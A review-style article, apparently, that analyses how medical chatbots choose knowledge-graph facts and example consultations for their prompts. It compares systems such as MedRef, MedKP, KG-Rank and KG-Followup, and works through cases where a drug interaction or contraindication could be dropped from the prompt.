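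The researchers highlight the 8-billion-parameter model's BERTScore of 0.884, which measures how similar ILlama's replies are to those of doctors on the consultation website HealthCareMagic. The same model scored 0.844 without retrieval and 0.786 with passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. Since all three versions were trained on consultations, the differences suggest that the graph documents made replies more like the doctors', but they do not show that the replies were more accurate.

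The claim that ILlama hallucinates less comes from a separate test, which used questions from another website, iCliniq. Park and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to judge whether each reply contained information that was "fabricated or unsupported by evidence". ILlama's 8-billion-parameter version did better than its smaller version and an older system, ChatDoctor. But they gave o1 only the reply, without the patient's question, the retrieved documents or a doctor's answer, so it could not check whether any evidence supported the reply and had to rely on its own medical knowledge.

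In one example, a patient with a cough, a fever and a loss of taste after a wedding asked whether it could be COVID-19 and what to do. ILlama's larger version replied that a viral upper respiratory infection was more likely and suggested a chest X-ray. It never mentioned COVID-19 or a test for it, although the part of the graph used for the reply included a PCR test. Park and colleagues call this the most balanced of the three replies they compare, though they acknowledge that their metrics don't fully capture clinical safety.

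### Facts that are missing, outdated or wrong

Even perfect retrieval can only return what the graph contains. Building a large graph by hand is slow, so many developers now use language models to extract triplets from medical texts, which introduces errors.

*MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds one of the largest graphs of this kind from about 10 million PubMed abstracts, with 156,275 entities and 2,971,384 triplets. For each abstract, a tool marks the entities. A language model then proposes relations between them 50 times, and the program keeps a triplet only if it appears in at least 60% of the runs.

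Two annotators with doctorates and training in both medicine and computer science compared 2,767 triplets with their source abstracts, and each judged more than 86% valid. In a sample of 83,438 triplets, GPT-4.1 rated 85.4% valid and DeepSeek-v3 rated 88.1% valid. These percentages include triplets rated "likely correct". They measure whether triplets match their abstracts, which may themselves be wrong.

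The annotators also rated triplets before the program merged duplicates. If well-supported facts appear in many abstracts and errors appear only once, merging removes more copies of the correct triplets, and the error rate would be higher in the finished graph than in the sample. Even at an error rate of 12%, about 350,000 of the graph's triplets would be invalid. The graph still raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, from 59.9% to 68.3%.

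For patients' questions, the graph's gaps may matter as much as its errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that abstracts often leave out doses and results for subgroups. The graph has six types of entity, including genes, diseases and chemicals, but no separate type for symptoms. It also contains nothing published after 2023.

Old claims can be hard to dislodge. Each triplet has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and when another abstract repeats the triplet, the program updates the score:

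new confidence = 1 − (1 − old confidence) × (1 − confidence of the new occurrence)

A triplet with a score of 0.7 that reappears with a score of 0.9 rises to 0.97. Under this rule, repetition can only raise the score, so a mistaken belief that many papers shared for decades could end up close to 1. A later paper that reports a different relation between the same two entities can displace the old triplet, because the program keeps only one relation per pair and a language model chooses which. But sometimes both relations are true. For example, painkillers treat headaches, and taking them too often causes headaches, but this graph can keep only one of these facts.

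### Using quality scores when answering

Most systems that estimate the quality of triplets use the estimate only to decide what goes into the graph. In August 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether the estimate could also help when the chatbot answers questions. They had language models extract triplets from Chinese diabetes guidelines and gave each triplet a quality score. Part of the score reflects whether the triplet is well formed, for example whether its entities are the right type for the relation. The larger part reflects the evidence for it, such as how many models extracted it and whether an expert approved it.

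Experts judged 859 (45%) of 1,888 sampled triplets to be wrong, which shows the need for such a score. The sample came from a newer edition of the guidelines, and most of the triplets were produced by models the researchers had not used before. Of the wrong triplets, 500 contradicted the source passage or had no support in it, and 28 stated the relationship backwards. Another 57 left out a condition, for example by turning advice for one group of patients into advice for everyone. Hu and colleagues warn that these may be especially dangerous. A check of the triplets' form would miss many of these errors, because nothing in the triplet shows that a condition is missing.

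The quality score separates correct triplets from wrong ones only moderately well. In pairs of one correct and one wrong triplet from this sample, the correct one scores higher about 75% of the time.

When a question comes in, the program collects triplets within two hops and ranks them by

score = 0.4 × quality + 0.6 × relevance

Relevance here is only the confidence of the entity link, so all triplets around an exactly matched entity get the same relevance, and only quality determines their order, regardless of what the patient wants to know about that entity. The prompt includes the top 15 triplets, grouped by quality, and five passages from the guidelines. It instructs the model to rely on the best group and not to present facts from the weakest group as definite.

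Hu and colleagues tested the system on 301 questions for which they knew the required facts. Without retrieval, 16.3% of answers left out the required knowledge altogether, and 16.3% contradicted the graph or the guidelines. With the full system, these figures fell to 5.3% and 2.7%. Graph and text retrieval without quality scores accounted for much of the improvement, reducing omissions to 8.3%. Ranking by quality reduced omissions further, to 5.0%. Grouping the triplets in the prompt then reduced contradictions from 4.7% to 2.7%, though this difference could be due to chance.

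The same language model helped build the graph, wrote the answers and judged them, which could have inflated the results. But two diabetes clinicians who did not know which system had produced each answer also preferred the full system, rating it 4.68 out of 5 and the version without retrieval 4.21. A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the questions from facts already in the graph, while patients will ask about things it lacks.

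Sixteen answers left out required facts even though the graph contained all of them. Hu and colleagues traced 15 of these failures to entity linking, the two-hop search or the ranking, often because no word in the question matched the entity where the required facts began. In the other case, the prompt included the right triplet, but the model did not use it.

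## Filtering facts by how often their entities appear

MedRef's Triplet Filter counts how often each entity appears in the fetched triplets, removes triplets about entities that appear rarely, and keeps at most 25. The filter needs no training and doesn't compare triplets with what the patient wants to know.

### How MedRef's Triplet Filter works

The program starts with every medical entity that the patient or doctor has mentioned so far. It fetches the triplets that join these entities to their one-hop neighbours in CMeKG, the Chinese medical graph. It then does the following:

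1. It counts how many of the fetched triplets each entity appears in.
2. It sets a threshold, τ, to 1.
3. It keeps a triplet only if its head entity and its tail entity both have a count of at least τ.
4. If more than M triplets remain, it raises τ by 1 and repeats step 3.

Sun and colleagues set M to 25. The test in step 3 is

min(count of head, count of tail) ≥ τ

At τ = 1 nothing is lost, because every entity in a triplet appears at least once.

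Suppose a patient reports a fever, a headache and a cough, and the graph has 14 triplets for fever, 12 for headache and 10 for cough. Some neighbouring entities, such as influenza, are linked to all three symptoms, while others, such as asthma, are linked to only one.

| Neighbours linked to | Number of neighbours | Count of each | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three symptoms | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Two symptoms | 6 | 2 | 12 |
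| One symptom | 12 | 1 | 12 |

At τ = 1 the program keeps all 36 triplets, which is too many. At τ = 2 it drops the 12 neighbours linked to only one symptom and stops with 24 triplets. The symptoms appear in 14, 12 and 10 triplets, so they easily pass.

The rule favours facts linked to several of the things the patient mentioned, much as doctors do when they look for one illness that explains several symptoms. In this example, it keeps influenza, as well as meningitis, which can cause fever and headache, but removes asthma and migraine. If M were 20, τ would rise to 3 and only the 12 triplets about the four most widely shared neighbours would remain. The rule would then remove meningitis too, although it is the possibility that most needs urgent attention.

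This example is derived from the published rule and is not a result that Sun and colleagues report. It assumes that the graph has only one relation between any two entities and no links between the neighbours. Extra links would raise some counts. For instance, if two different relations joined migraine to headache, migraine would have a count of 2 and would stay.

### One symptom can leave the prompt empty

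If the patient mentions only a headache, and the graph links it to 30 neighbours, each neighbour has a count of 1. At τ = 1 the program keeps all 30 triplets, five more than the limit of 25. At τ = 2 it removes them all, because no neighbour appears twice. The program then stops because zero is below the limit, and the prompt contains no triplets.

This is also a derivation under the same assumptions. If headache had 25 neighbours, all 25 triplets would stay in the prompt. Adding one more fact about headaches to the graph could then reduce that number to zero. Sun and colleagues describe no fallback for this case.

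The problem is most likely at the start of a conversation, when a patient may have named only one complaint. As the conversation goes on, the program lists more entities, and they share more neighbours. But some of the new entities may be symptoms that the patient has denied, and the formula counts them like any others. The young woman with blood in her stool had no pain, but if the program lists "pain" as an entity, a disease that causes both bleeding and pain gets a count of 2.

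The entities that the patient mentions must also reach the threshold. If the patient takes a rarely prescribed drug that has only two triplets in the graph, the filter removes both when τ reaches 3, even if one is a warning about another drug the patient takes.

### How a contraindication can disappear

The woman with the sore knee mentioned both warfarin and ibuprofen. Each drug adds its own triplets, so both have high counts, and the rule would probably keep (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin). The rule favors direct links between two well-documented things that the patient has mentioned.

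But suppose she forgets to mention warfarin and writes only, "My knee has been sore and swollen since a hike. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin now appears among the fetched triplets only as a neighbour of ibuprofen, so its count is 1. Osteoarthritis may have a count of 3, because it causes knee pain and swelling and ibuprofen treats it. If the program has fetched more than 25 triplets, τ rises to 2, and the filter keeps osteoarthritis but removes warfarin. The prompt then contains evidence that ibuprofen helps with sore joints, but not that it interacts with warfarin, which would give the chatbot a reason to ask what else she takes.

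The same can happen to any contraindication attached to a single drug. Ibuprofen can set off a severe attack in some people with asthma. If the patient has not mentioned asthma, and nothing else in the conversation is linked to it, the filter removes this fact once τ is 2 or higher. Facts about a drug's uses are less likely to be removed, because patients tend to ask about a drug together with the complaint it treats.

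The loss matters most for drugs that few documents discuss. Developers could exempt interactions and contraindications from the count when the patient names a drug, but a drug with many of them could then fill most of the 25 places.

### The "Weak Kg" test

Sun and colleagues tested the filter by comparing MedRef with a variant called "Weak Kg", which collects the one-hop triplets of the entities in the latest message and picks 25 at random. The variant scored clearly lower than the full system. They concluded that adding unfiltered triplets introduces noise and harms the replies.

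The test cannot establish this, because the variant also changes which entities the program uses for retrieval. MedRef uses entities from the whole conversation, while Weak Kg uses only those in the current message. In the fifth turn of the consultation about blood in the stool, the patient asked whether to register with the proctology or the gastroenterology department. That message names no symptom, so Weak Kg could not have retrieved facts about bleeding, but the full system could still use the earlier messages. A worse reply at such a turn could come from the missing context rather than the missing filter. The number of triplets can also differ, since the filter often leaves fewer than 25. A cleaner test would take the set of triplets that MedRef fetched and randomly draw as many as the filter keeps.

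Even if the filter clearly beat random selection, that would be weak evidence for counting entities, because Sun and colleagues do not compare it with the obvious alternative of ranking triplets by their relevance to the patient's message. Doctors also often name diseases that fit several of a patient's symptoms, so a filter that keeps those diseases could raise entity-F1 without making any statement more accurate.

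### Counting links with a fixed number of places

In *MedKP*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) also choose facts by counting, but their method avoids the empty prompt. They used CMeKG and the same two collections of consultations as Sun and colleagues. Their program first keeps every triplet that joins two entities already in the conversation, so a link between ibuprofen and warfarin is kept if the patient has mentioned both. It then counts how often each unmentioned entity is related to the mentioned ones and adds the triplets for the top five.

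In the example with three symptoms, the top five would be the four neighbours linked to all three symptoms and one of the six linked to two, which gives 4 × 3 + 2 = 14 triplets. For the headache with 30 neighbours, the program would keep five triplets, but all 30 neighbours tie and the formula doesn't determine which five to keep. A contraindication attached to one drug would still be dropped if any five entities had more links.

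Wu and colleagues report that their system greatly reduces hallucination, but most of the improvement probably came from training on consultations. They had GPT-4 rate 500 replies from each collection on a scale from 0 (no hallucination) to 10. On MedDG, the base model, which had no training on consultations, scored 2.60, and a version with facts from the graph scored 0.97. A version that labelled earlier messages with their entities and the doctor's actions, but used no facts from the graph, scored 1.03. The instructions to GPT-4 also define hallucination as patient information that conflicts with the conversation or does not appear in it, so a reply with a false statement about a drug could still get a perfect score.

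### Ranking by similarity and variety

*KG-Rank* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) retrieves one-hop triplets from UMLS, where a single entity can have thousands of relations. It then ranks the triplets by how close they are in meaning to the question.

This can fill the prompt with near-duplicates. For a question about ibuprofen and a sore knee, the top triplets might state that ibuprofen treats joint pain, back pain and muscle pain. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried a ranking that penalises repetition:

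score = similarity to the question − w × similarity to triplets already chosen

The weight w grows as the program chooses more triplets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has already chosen "ibuprofen treats joint pain" and w is 0.5. "Ibuprofen treats back pain" has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and 0.90 to the chosen triplet, so it scores 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. "Ibuprofen interacts with warfarin" has similarities of 0.65 and 0.40, so it scores 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, and the program chooses it next. In this example, the penalty for repetition keeps the kind of fact that MedRef's count can remove.

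Yang and colleagues also tried a third ranking. Like HyKGE, it has the language model draft an answer first, then looks for triplets similar to the question and draft together. With GPT-4, all three rankings beat the model without triplets on each of four question sets, by 0.35 to 3.78 points of ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score. The best and worst of the three never differed by more than 0.9 points. Re-ranking the triplets with a model that processes the question and the triplet together improved on plain similarity ranking by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

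The triplets also changed some of the advice. One question was about diet for a 53-year-old man with acute kidney and liver failure. The recommended protein intake was 1.6 to 2.2 grams per kilogram of body weight a day in Llama 2's answer without KG-Rank, and 0.8 to 1.0 with it. Yang and colleagues consider the lower range safer, but they had not yet asked physicians to check the answers.

Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*, filter facts by their similarity to the question. Their graph, SPOKE, has 42 million nodes and 160 million relations from 41 databases. The program finds the disease in the question and turns each triplet about it into a sentence. It keeps a sentence only if its similarity to the question is at least 0.5 and above the 75th percentile for all the triplets about that disease. The percentile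 test removes three quarters of the sentences. The 0.5 minimum can remove the rest, so this program can also return nothing, but only when no fact is similar enough to the question.

Soman and colleagues allow far more facts than MedRef does. Their results levelled off as they added triplets, and they settled on a limit of 100 to 200. The system did much worse on questions about two diseases, where the average overlap between its answers and the correct set was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for questions about one disease. Patients with several conditions would often need answers about two diseases. The system also searches mainly by disease. If it finds no disease in a message, it uses the five disease names most similar to the whole text, which is a poor basis for choosing facts for someone who has only described symptoms.

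The table applies each rule to the two earlier examples.

| System | Basis for choosing | Three symptoms, 36 triplets | One symptom, 30 triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRef | Count of both entities | 24 | 0 |
| MedKP | Links to mentioned entities | 14 | 5, from a 30-way tie |
| KG-Rank | Similarity, with or without variety | A preset number | A preset number |
| SPOKE-based system | Similarity cut-offs | About 9 at most | About 8 at most |

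The accuracy scores for KG-Rank and the SPOKE-based system are out of date. On multiple-choice questions about diseases and genes, SPOKE triplets raised Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 53% and GPT-4's from 68% to 74%. Both models were superseded long ago. GPT-4, the stronger of the two, gained much less, and current models might gain less still.

Similarity ranking usually scores each triplet alone, even though a fact may matter only in combination with another. Counting partly avoids this weakness. In *CAFF*, Dhifallah and Liu trained a filter for searches of up to three hops. It scores each triplet based on the triplets kept at the previous hop. For example, a fact about what a gene does is relevant only if the program has already found that this gene causes the patient's disease. On a graph of rare diseases, the filter's F1 for picking the right triplets was 0.58, compared with 0.50 for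 a version that scored triplets without using the previous hop.

The filter was still unreliable after being trained to recognize relevant triplets. In realistic use, it kept 69% of the relevant triplets that place a disease or symptom in a broader category, but only 3% of those that link a disease to its signs and symptoms, which patients' questions depend on heavily. Lowering the threshold recovered many of these links but let in more irrelevant ones. Dhifallah and Liu tested only the choice of triplets, not the answers a language model would write from them.

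### The case for keeping rare facts

The triplet "influenza causes fever" gives a language model no new information. If the same is true of other common facts, a filter that favours well-connected entities may fill the prompt with redundant information.

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, tested how accurately models answer questions about rare facts. They took triplets from SNOMED CT, a large graph of clinical terms, and counted how many PubMed papers mention both entities in each. Of the 28,375 triplets in their test set, 81% had fewer than ten such papers. They turned the triplets into questions such as "What is diabetes treated by?" BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on medical papers, was 23% less accurate in relative terms on these rare facts than on facts with at least 1,000 papers, and Llama 2 was 17% less accurate. Newer models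 will answer more of these questions correctly.

In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba made the opposite choice from MedRef's. They wanted questions that would train a model to search for medical information instead of relying on memory. Because models can answer questions about common diseases and drugs without searching, the team started from the entities with the fewest relations in their graph, such as rare diseases and seldom-used treatments. Even so, leading models could answer most of the first batch of questions from memory or with very little searching, and the researchers had to make them harder. This suggests that current models also know a good deal about rare entities, so a triplet about a common one is even less likely to add anything.

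Retrieval programs can themselves be worse at finding rare facts. In *STAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "long-tail path bias". They studied programs that learn to follow chains of relations through a general-knowledge graph, and labelled the least frequent 20% of chains in the training data as rare. For one program on one question set, rare chains accounted for 55.5% of the errors but only 17.9% of the successes. When they gave rare chains more weight during training, the share of all questions on which the program failed with a rare chain fell modestly, from 6.7% to 5.8% on that question set and from 3.8% to 3.2% on another.

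The problem also affects text retrieval. Delile, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Based Retriever Captures the Long Tail of Biomedical Knowledge*, point out that more than 84,000 cancer articles mention a single drug target, EGFR. A similarity search can fill its results with passages about such a topic and miss everything else. To prevent this, their program uses a graph that links each passage to the entities it mentions. It takes a few passages from each entity near the one in the question, preferring recent and highly cited papers, so it samples a heavily studied gene no more often than an obscure one.

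Delile and colleagues compared the two methods on questions about drug targets for eight diseases. With 250 passages, the graph method found 43% of the documents that experts had linked to the disease and a relevant gene, while similarity search found 17%. Retrieving rare material also brings in noise. At best, about 12% of the documents the graph method returned were on the experts' list, though the list was incomplete. Delile and colleagues did not test the answers, but they warn that this noise could affect them.

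### Common facts for common complaints

The objection applies only partly to MedRef, which defines frequency differently from these studies. Yi and colleagues count papers, Lin and colleagues count relations in the whole graph, and Li and colleagues count training examples. MedRef counts only the triplets fetched for one conversation. A rare disease and influenza both get a count of 3 if each is linked to all three of a patient's symptoms, while a well-known disease linked to one symptom gets a count of 1.

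Rare diseases tend to have fewer recorded links in the graph. If the graph lists only one symptom of a rare disease, that disease cannot get a count above 1 from symptoms, even if the patient reports several of its other symptoms. The filter then leaves facts about the disease out of the prompt because the graph is incomplete.

There is also a good reason to favor common facts: most people with a fever, a headache and a cough have an ordinary infection, so a reply based on facts about ordinary infections will usually suit them. A prompt full of rare diseases could lead to replies that frighten these patients or send them for tests they don't need. MedDG consists mainly of consultations about 12 digestive diseases, so a preference for well-connected facts may work well there. KaMed covers more than 100 hospital departments, and MedRef's lead over DFMed in entity-F1 was 0.6 points on it, compared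 with 1.2 on MedDG. Many other differences between the two datasets could explain the smaller lead.

An average score over such consultations is a poor measure of how well a chatbot answers the few patients who need a rare fact. A more informative test of a filter for a patient-facing chatbot would use questions whose answers depend on a warning about one drug. Clinicians could then compare the same model's answers when facts are filtered by how often their entities appear, by similarity ranking, and by a mixture of the two.

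Combining the graph with similarity to the question may well work best. Delile and colleagues averaged each passage's rank from the graph with its similarity to the question. With 50 passages, this roughly doubled both the share of relevant documents found and the share of returned documents that were relevant, compared with the graph method alone. The graph kept any one topic from crowding out the rest, and similarity removed irrelevant passages.

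## Choosing example conversations for the prompt

The demonstration in the prompt is there mainly to show the model how to reply, but the model can also copy its medical content.

### What an example can teach

A stored consultation can show a model things that are hard to write as instructions, such as how a doctor talks to a worried patient and what to ask before giving advice. Sun and colleagues describe MedRef's demonstration as a guide to the format of the reply.

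An example conversation is weak evidence for a medical fact. The doctor was writing to someone else, perhaps years ago, and "you can take ibuprofen" may have been right for that patient but wrong for the current one. The advice may also never have been checked, whereas an editor can correct a triplet in the knowledge graph once and the correction will apply to every future patient.

Examples can also raise scores without being correct. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, cite earlier work in which examples with invalid reasoning steps helped models nearly as much as valid ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples did not improve the mathematical reasoning of recent strong models and mainly helped them produce the expected format. So a chatbot that scores higher with examples has not necessarily learned any medicine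 from them.

### MedRef's Demo Selector

MedRef takes its demonstrations from the conversations in its training data. The program has already sorted these by the medical entities in each patient's first message. For a new patient, it does the following:

1. It looks for stored conversations whose first message contains exactly the same set of entities as the new patient's first message.
2. If there are none, it takes every conversation whose first message shares at least one entity with the new patient's.
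3. It converts the first messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the conversation whose list is most similar to the new patient's.
4. It cuts a short span out of that conversation, around the turn that the new conversation has reached.

Step 3 uses cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b, this is

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a as a vector. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

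The woman on warfarin names five entities in her first message, so an exact match is unlikely. Step 2 would then admit any conversation that mentions knee pain or ibuprofen. The closest message might come from a healthy runner who wrote, "My knee is sore and swollen since a race. Can I take ibuprofen?", and whose doctor said yes. The two messages may still be rated as similar, even though the woman's use of warfarin completely changes the right answer.

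Exact matching can also go wrong when a patient denies a symptom. In the consultation about blood in the stool, Sun and colleagues highlight both "blood" and "diarrhea" as entities in the young woman's first message, although she wrote that she did not have diarrhoea. Step 1 would group her with patients who have both symptoms. Bloody diarrhoea suggests different causes, such as an infection. Step 3 might correct this, but only if the group includes a patient more like her.

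For step 4, the program numbers the messages in the stored conversation, so that the patient's first message is 1, the doctor's first reply is 2, and so on. At turn t, it starts from position

i = 2t − 1

and takes the messages from i − ξ to i + ξ, where ξ is the window size. Sun and colleagues set ξ to 2. At turn 3, i is 5, so the span runs from message 3 to message 7. These are the patient's second message, the doctor's second reply, the patient's third message, the doctor's third reply and the patient's fourth message. At the very start or end of the stored conversation, the program takes the first or last four messages instead.

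| Current turn | Position i | Messages in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 to 9 |

The table assumes a long stored conversation. The published rule for the end of a conversation applies when i ≥ T − ξ. Sun and colleagues define T as the number of turns, but i counts messages. Taken literally, the rule would already apply at turn 3 of a six-turn conversation, where i = 5 and T − ξ = 6 − 2 = 4. The demonstration would then show a doctor wrapping up while the new patient was still describing symptoms. Sun and colleagues probably meant T to be the number of messages in this rule.

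From turn 3 onwards, the span no longer includes the first message, which was the reason for choosing the conversation. The language model receives a doctor's advice without the complaint that led to it, which makes differences between the two patients harder to detect.

The Demo Selector chooses an example conversation from the patient's first message and never changes it. Suppose the woman first asks only about her knee and ibuprofen, then mentions warfarin at turn 3. MedRef's fact retrieval can use the mention of warfarin because it takes entities from the whole conversation. But the Demo Selector keeps the healthy runner's consultation and moves to a later part of it based only on the turn number, perhaps the part where the doctor recommends ibuprofen. Matching again at each turn, using everything the patient has said, would avoid this.

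Sun and colleagues tested the selector with a variant called "Weak Demo", which uses randomly chosen examples. They report that this variant scored significantly lower and conclude that matching the example to the patient matters. Removing the example altogether also lowered MedRef's scores.

These scores measure how closely a reply resembles the real doctor's. An example conversation about the same complaint will often contain entities that the real doctor mentioned, so a model can raise its entity-F1 by copying from it. A random conversation about another complaint gives the model the wrong entities to copy. The drop in "Weak Demo" could mean that the model takes medical content from its examples, which would be a safety concern as well as a benefit. If the researchers trained the model with matched examples and used random ones only in testing, the unfamiliar prompts could also explain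 part of the drop.

### KG-Followup: examples the graph cannot handle

A chatbot that asks good questions may find out about the warfarin before it gives any advice. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Knowledge to Care*, a different team from MedRef's, built a system called KG-Followup that writes follow-up questions with the help of a graph and examples. It works from the patient's message and, where there is one, a health record:

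1. The language model writes a first list of questions from its own knowledge.
2. The model extracts the medical entities, and the program links them to nodes in PrimeKG. It searches outwards from each node and keeps the concepts that these searches have in common. The model ranks them and writes questions about the top ten.
3. The model names two worst-case and two best-case diagnoses, and writes two questions to help rule out each one.
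4. For each pair of an entity and a possible diagnosis, the program samples 30 of the shortest paths between them in the graph. The model picks the most relevant path and writes questions about the concepts along it.
5. The program groups similar questions and the model merges those that overlap. In one of the two tests, this reduced about 30 questions to 20.

For a 35-year-old man with sharp stomach pains and gas, the graph led to questions about weight loss and diarrhoea, both on the reference list. The diarrhoea question added little, because the model's first list already included a question about changes in bowel movements.

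KG-Followup also puts four examples in its prompts. MedRef selects a conversation that resembles the current one, whereas KG-Followup selects cases that its graph cannot handle, because the message contains no symptoms or its entities match no node. One such message was a question about how often a newborn should be vaccinated. With random examples, KG-Followup asked whether the baby had been sick recently. With the selected examples, it asked which country the family lives in, which matters because vaccination schedules differ between countries.

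To test the system, the researchers built ClinicalInquiryBench from 1,498 HealthBench conversations. They used Claude 4 to find the physicians' criteria that call for more information and to reword them as questions, about five per conversation. Each question has a weight that reflects its importance. The score is

recall = weight of the reference questions asked ÷ weight of all reference questions

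They also used FollowupBench, a set of 250 cases written by experts. The table gives recall with Claude Sonnet as the language model, when each method generates 20 questions on the first benchmark's test set and 40 on FollowupBench.

| Method | ClinicalInquiryBench | FollowupBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet alone | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| FollowupQ, the best earlier method | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| KG-Followup, no examples | 0.72 | 0.81 |
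| KG-Followup, random examples | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| KG-Followup, selected examples | 0.77 | 0.82 |

On ClinicalInquiryBench, random examples did not improve the score, so the improvement came entirely from how the examples were chosen. This gain of 0.05 over random examples was the largest in the study. The gain was only 0.01 on FollowupBench, and 0.01 on both benchmarks with the smaller model Claude Haiku. A variant that chose cases on which the system had scored zero did about as well, with 0.75 on the ClinicalInquiryBench test set.

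The graph does not explain the whole rise from 0.66 to 0.72 either, because the questions in step 3 do not use it. In a separate test with Claude Haiku on FollowupBench, adding graph paths to those questions raised recall from 0.72 to 0.75. But it also raised the number of questions from 26 to 34, and asking more questions tends to raise recall. Merging questions may also raise recall, because "Have you had any nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea?" counts as one question but can match three on the reference list. In the tests with Claude Sonnet, the same model wrote the questions and was the main judge of them.

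Recall measures how many of the useful questions a system asks, not whether its statements are accurate. A question such as "Do you take any other medicines?" contains no factual claim, and a system could ask every question on the list and then give dangerous advice. The system writes all its questions at once, so no patient answered them. Sun, Yu and colleagues did not penalise extra questions that were not on the reference list, reasoning that many would be clinically valid, but a patient with a sore knee may not want to answer 20 questions.

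### Medprompt and reasoning models

Medprompt, a well-known earlier system that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, matches examples to each question. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts. First, the program finds the solved exam questions closest in meaning to the new one (its nearest neighbours). Second, each solved question comes with a step-by-step explanation that GPT-4 wrote, and the researchers discarded explanations that led to a wrong answer. Third, the model answers the new question several times with the options in different orders, and the program takes the most common answer.

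GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA with Medprompt, compared with 78.9% for the original GPT-4 without examples. That gain comes from all three parts of Medprompt and from a newer version of the model, so it does not show how much the examples contributed.

Nori and colleagues then tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason before it answers. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples. Adding five examples significantly lowered its average accuracy over three runs. The researchers suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model. On their other benchmarks, examples generally made no difference or lowered scores, while taking the most common of several answers raised scores on every one. Examples probably helped older models more because the explanations in them showed how to reason step by step, which o1-preview already did.

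That model is now two years old, and tests on newer ones give mixed results. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of patient records, includes a 75-item pilot that compared four ways of prompting three models. Solved examples worked best only on imaging tasks. A plain instruction worked best for retrieving information, asking for step-by-step reasoning worked best for diagnosis, and a structured prompt worked best for writing summaries. The examples came from the cases that the largest number of models had solved without help. This is nearly the opposite of KG-Followup's approach, and the models may have learned little from such easy cases. The type of prompt could matter more than the choice of model, since Mistral 3 outperformed GPT 5.3 when Mistral was told to reason step by step and GPT was given a plain instruction.

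In *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Llama-70B, did improve steadily as the number of examples grew. Most other models showed no consistent gain and often gave more answers in an invalid form. In a classification task, examples can show the cutoff between a yes and a no, which even a model that reasons well cannot infer in advance. Neither study tested conversations with patients, where the example would mainly show what to ask and how to say it.

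### When similar examples help and when they distract

The best evidence for using similar examples comes from exam questions. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing examples on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with eight examples for Llama 3.1 and five for GPT-4o mini.

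| Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Random | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Chosen to cover more topics | 70.2 | 72.4 |

Nearest neighbours clearly beat random examples, but they were often redundant, like the near-identical triplets that a similarity ranking can return. The researchers' method, TopicK, estimates which topics a question requires and the model's existing knowledge of each. It then adds examples on required topics that earlier examples have not covered, favouring those where the model's knowledge is weak.

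One of their cases is a general science test question about what to call organisms that mainly eat plants. One of the chosen examples asks what herbivores mainly eat and gives the answer "plants". That example practically contains the answer to the test question, so it works as a retrieved fact. This is useful when the examples come from an exam with a checked answer key, but in a stored consultation the "answer" is whatever one doctor told one patient.

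In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) used 36 published clinical cases to test Medprompt on tasks closer to a doctor's work. They compared three similar examples with three random ones and kept the rest of the method the same. The table shows the percentage of correct options that each model selected for two of the tasks.

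| Task and model | Plain prompt | Medprompt, random examples | Medprompt, similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, GPT-4o | 71.0 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| Treatment, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.6 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Treatment, Llama 3.3 | 72.8 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Tests to order, GPT-4o | 24.8 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Tests to order, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.5 | 66.8 | 71.5 |
| Tests to order, Llama 3.3 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 41.8 |

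GPT-4o scored almost 16 points lower on treatment with similar examples than with random ones, and Llama scored 21 points lower on choosing tests. Similar examples helped the other two models choose tests. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that closely matched examples may narrow the range of situations the model considers. For a patient with a sore knee, three example consultations about sports injuries could make the model less likely to mention bleeding into the joint.

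The study is too small to settle the question. The researchers set aside 30% of the cases as examples, so the program picked three "similar" cases from only about ten for treatment and about six for tests, and the ones it picked may not have been very similar. The score also counts only how many of the correct options a model selected and doesn't penalize wrong ones. A model that became more cautious after seeing the examples would lose points even if everything it selected was right.

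A model can also copy the wrong feature of an example. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical model. Three hand-picked examples cut the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy on MedMCQA from 47.6% to 35.7%, and its measured bias towards particular answer letters more than tripled. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model picked up accidental patterns from the examples. Example chats with patients have no answer letters, but they have other accidental patterns. If most of the stored consultations end by recommending rest at home, the model may tend to recommend that too.

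### Details copied from the example

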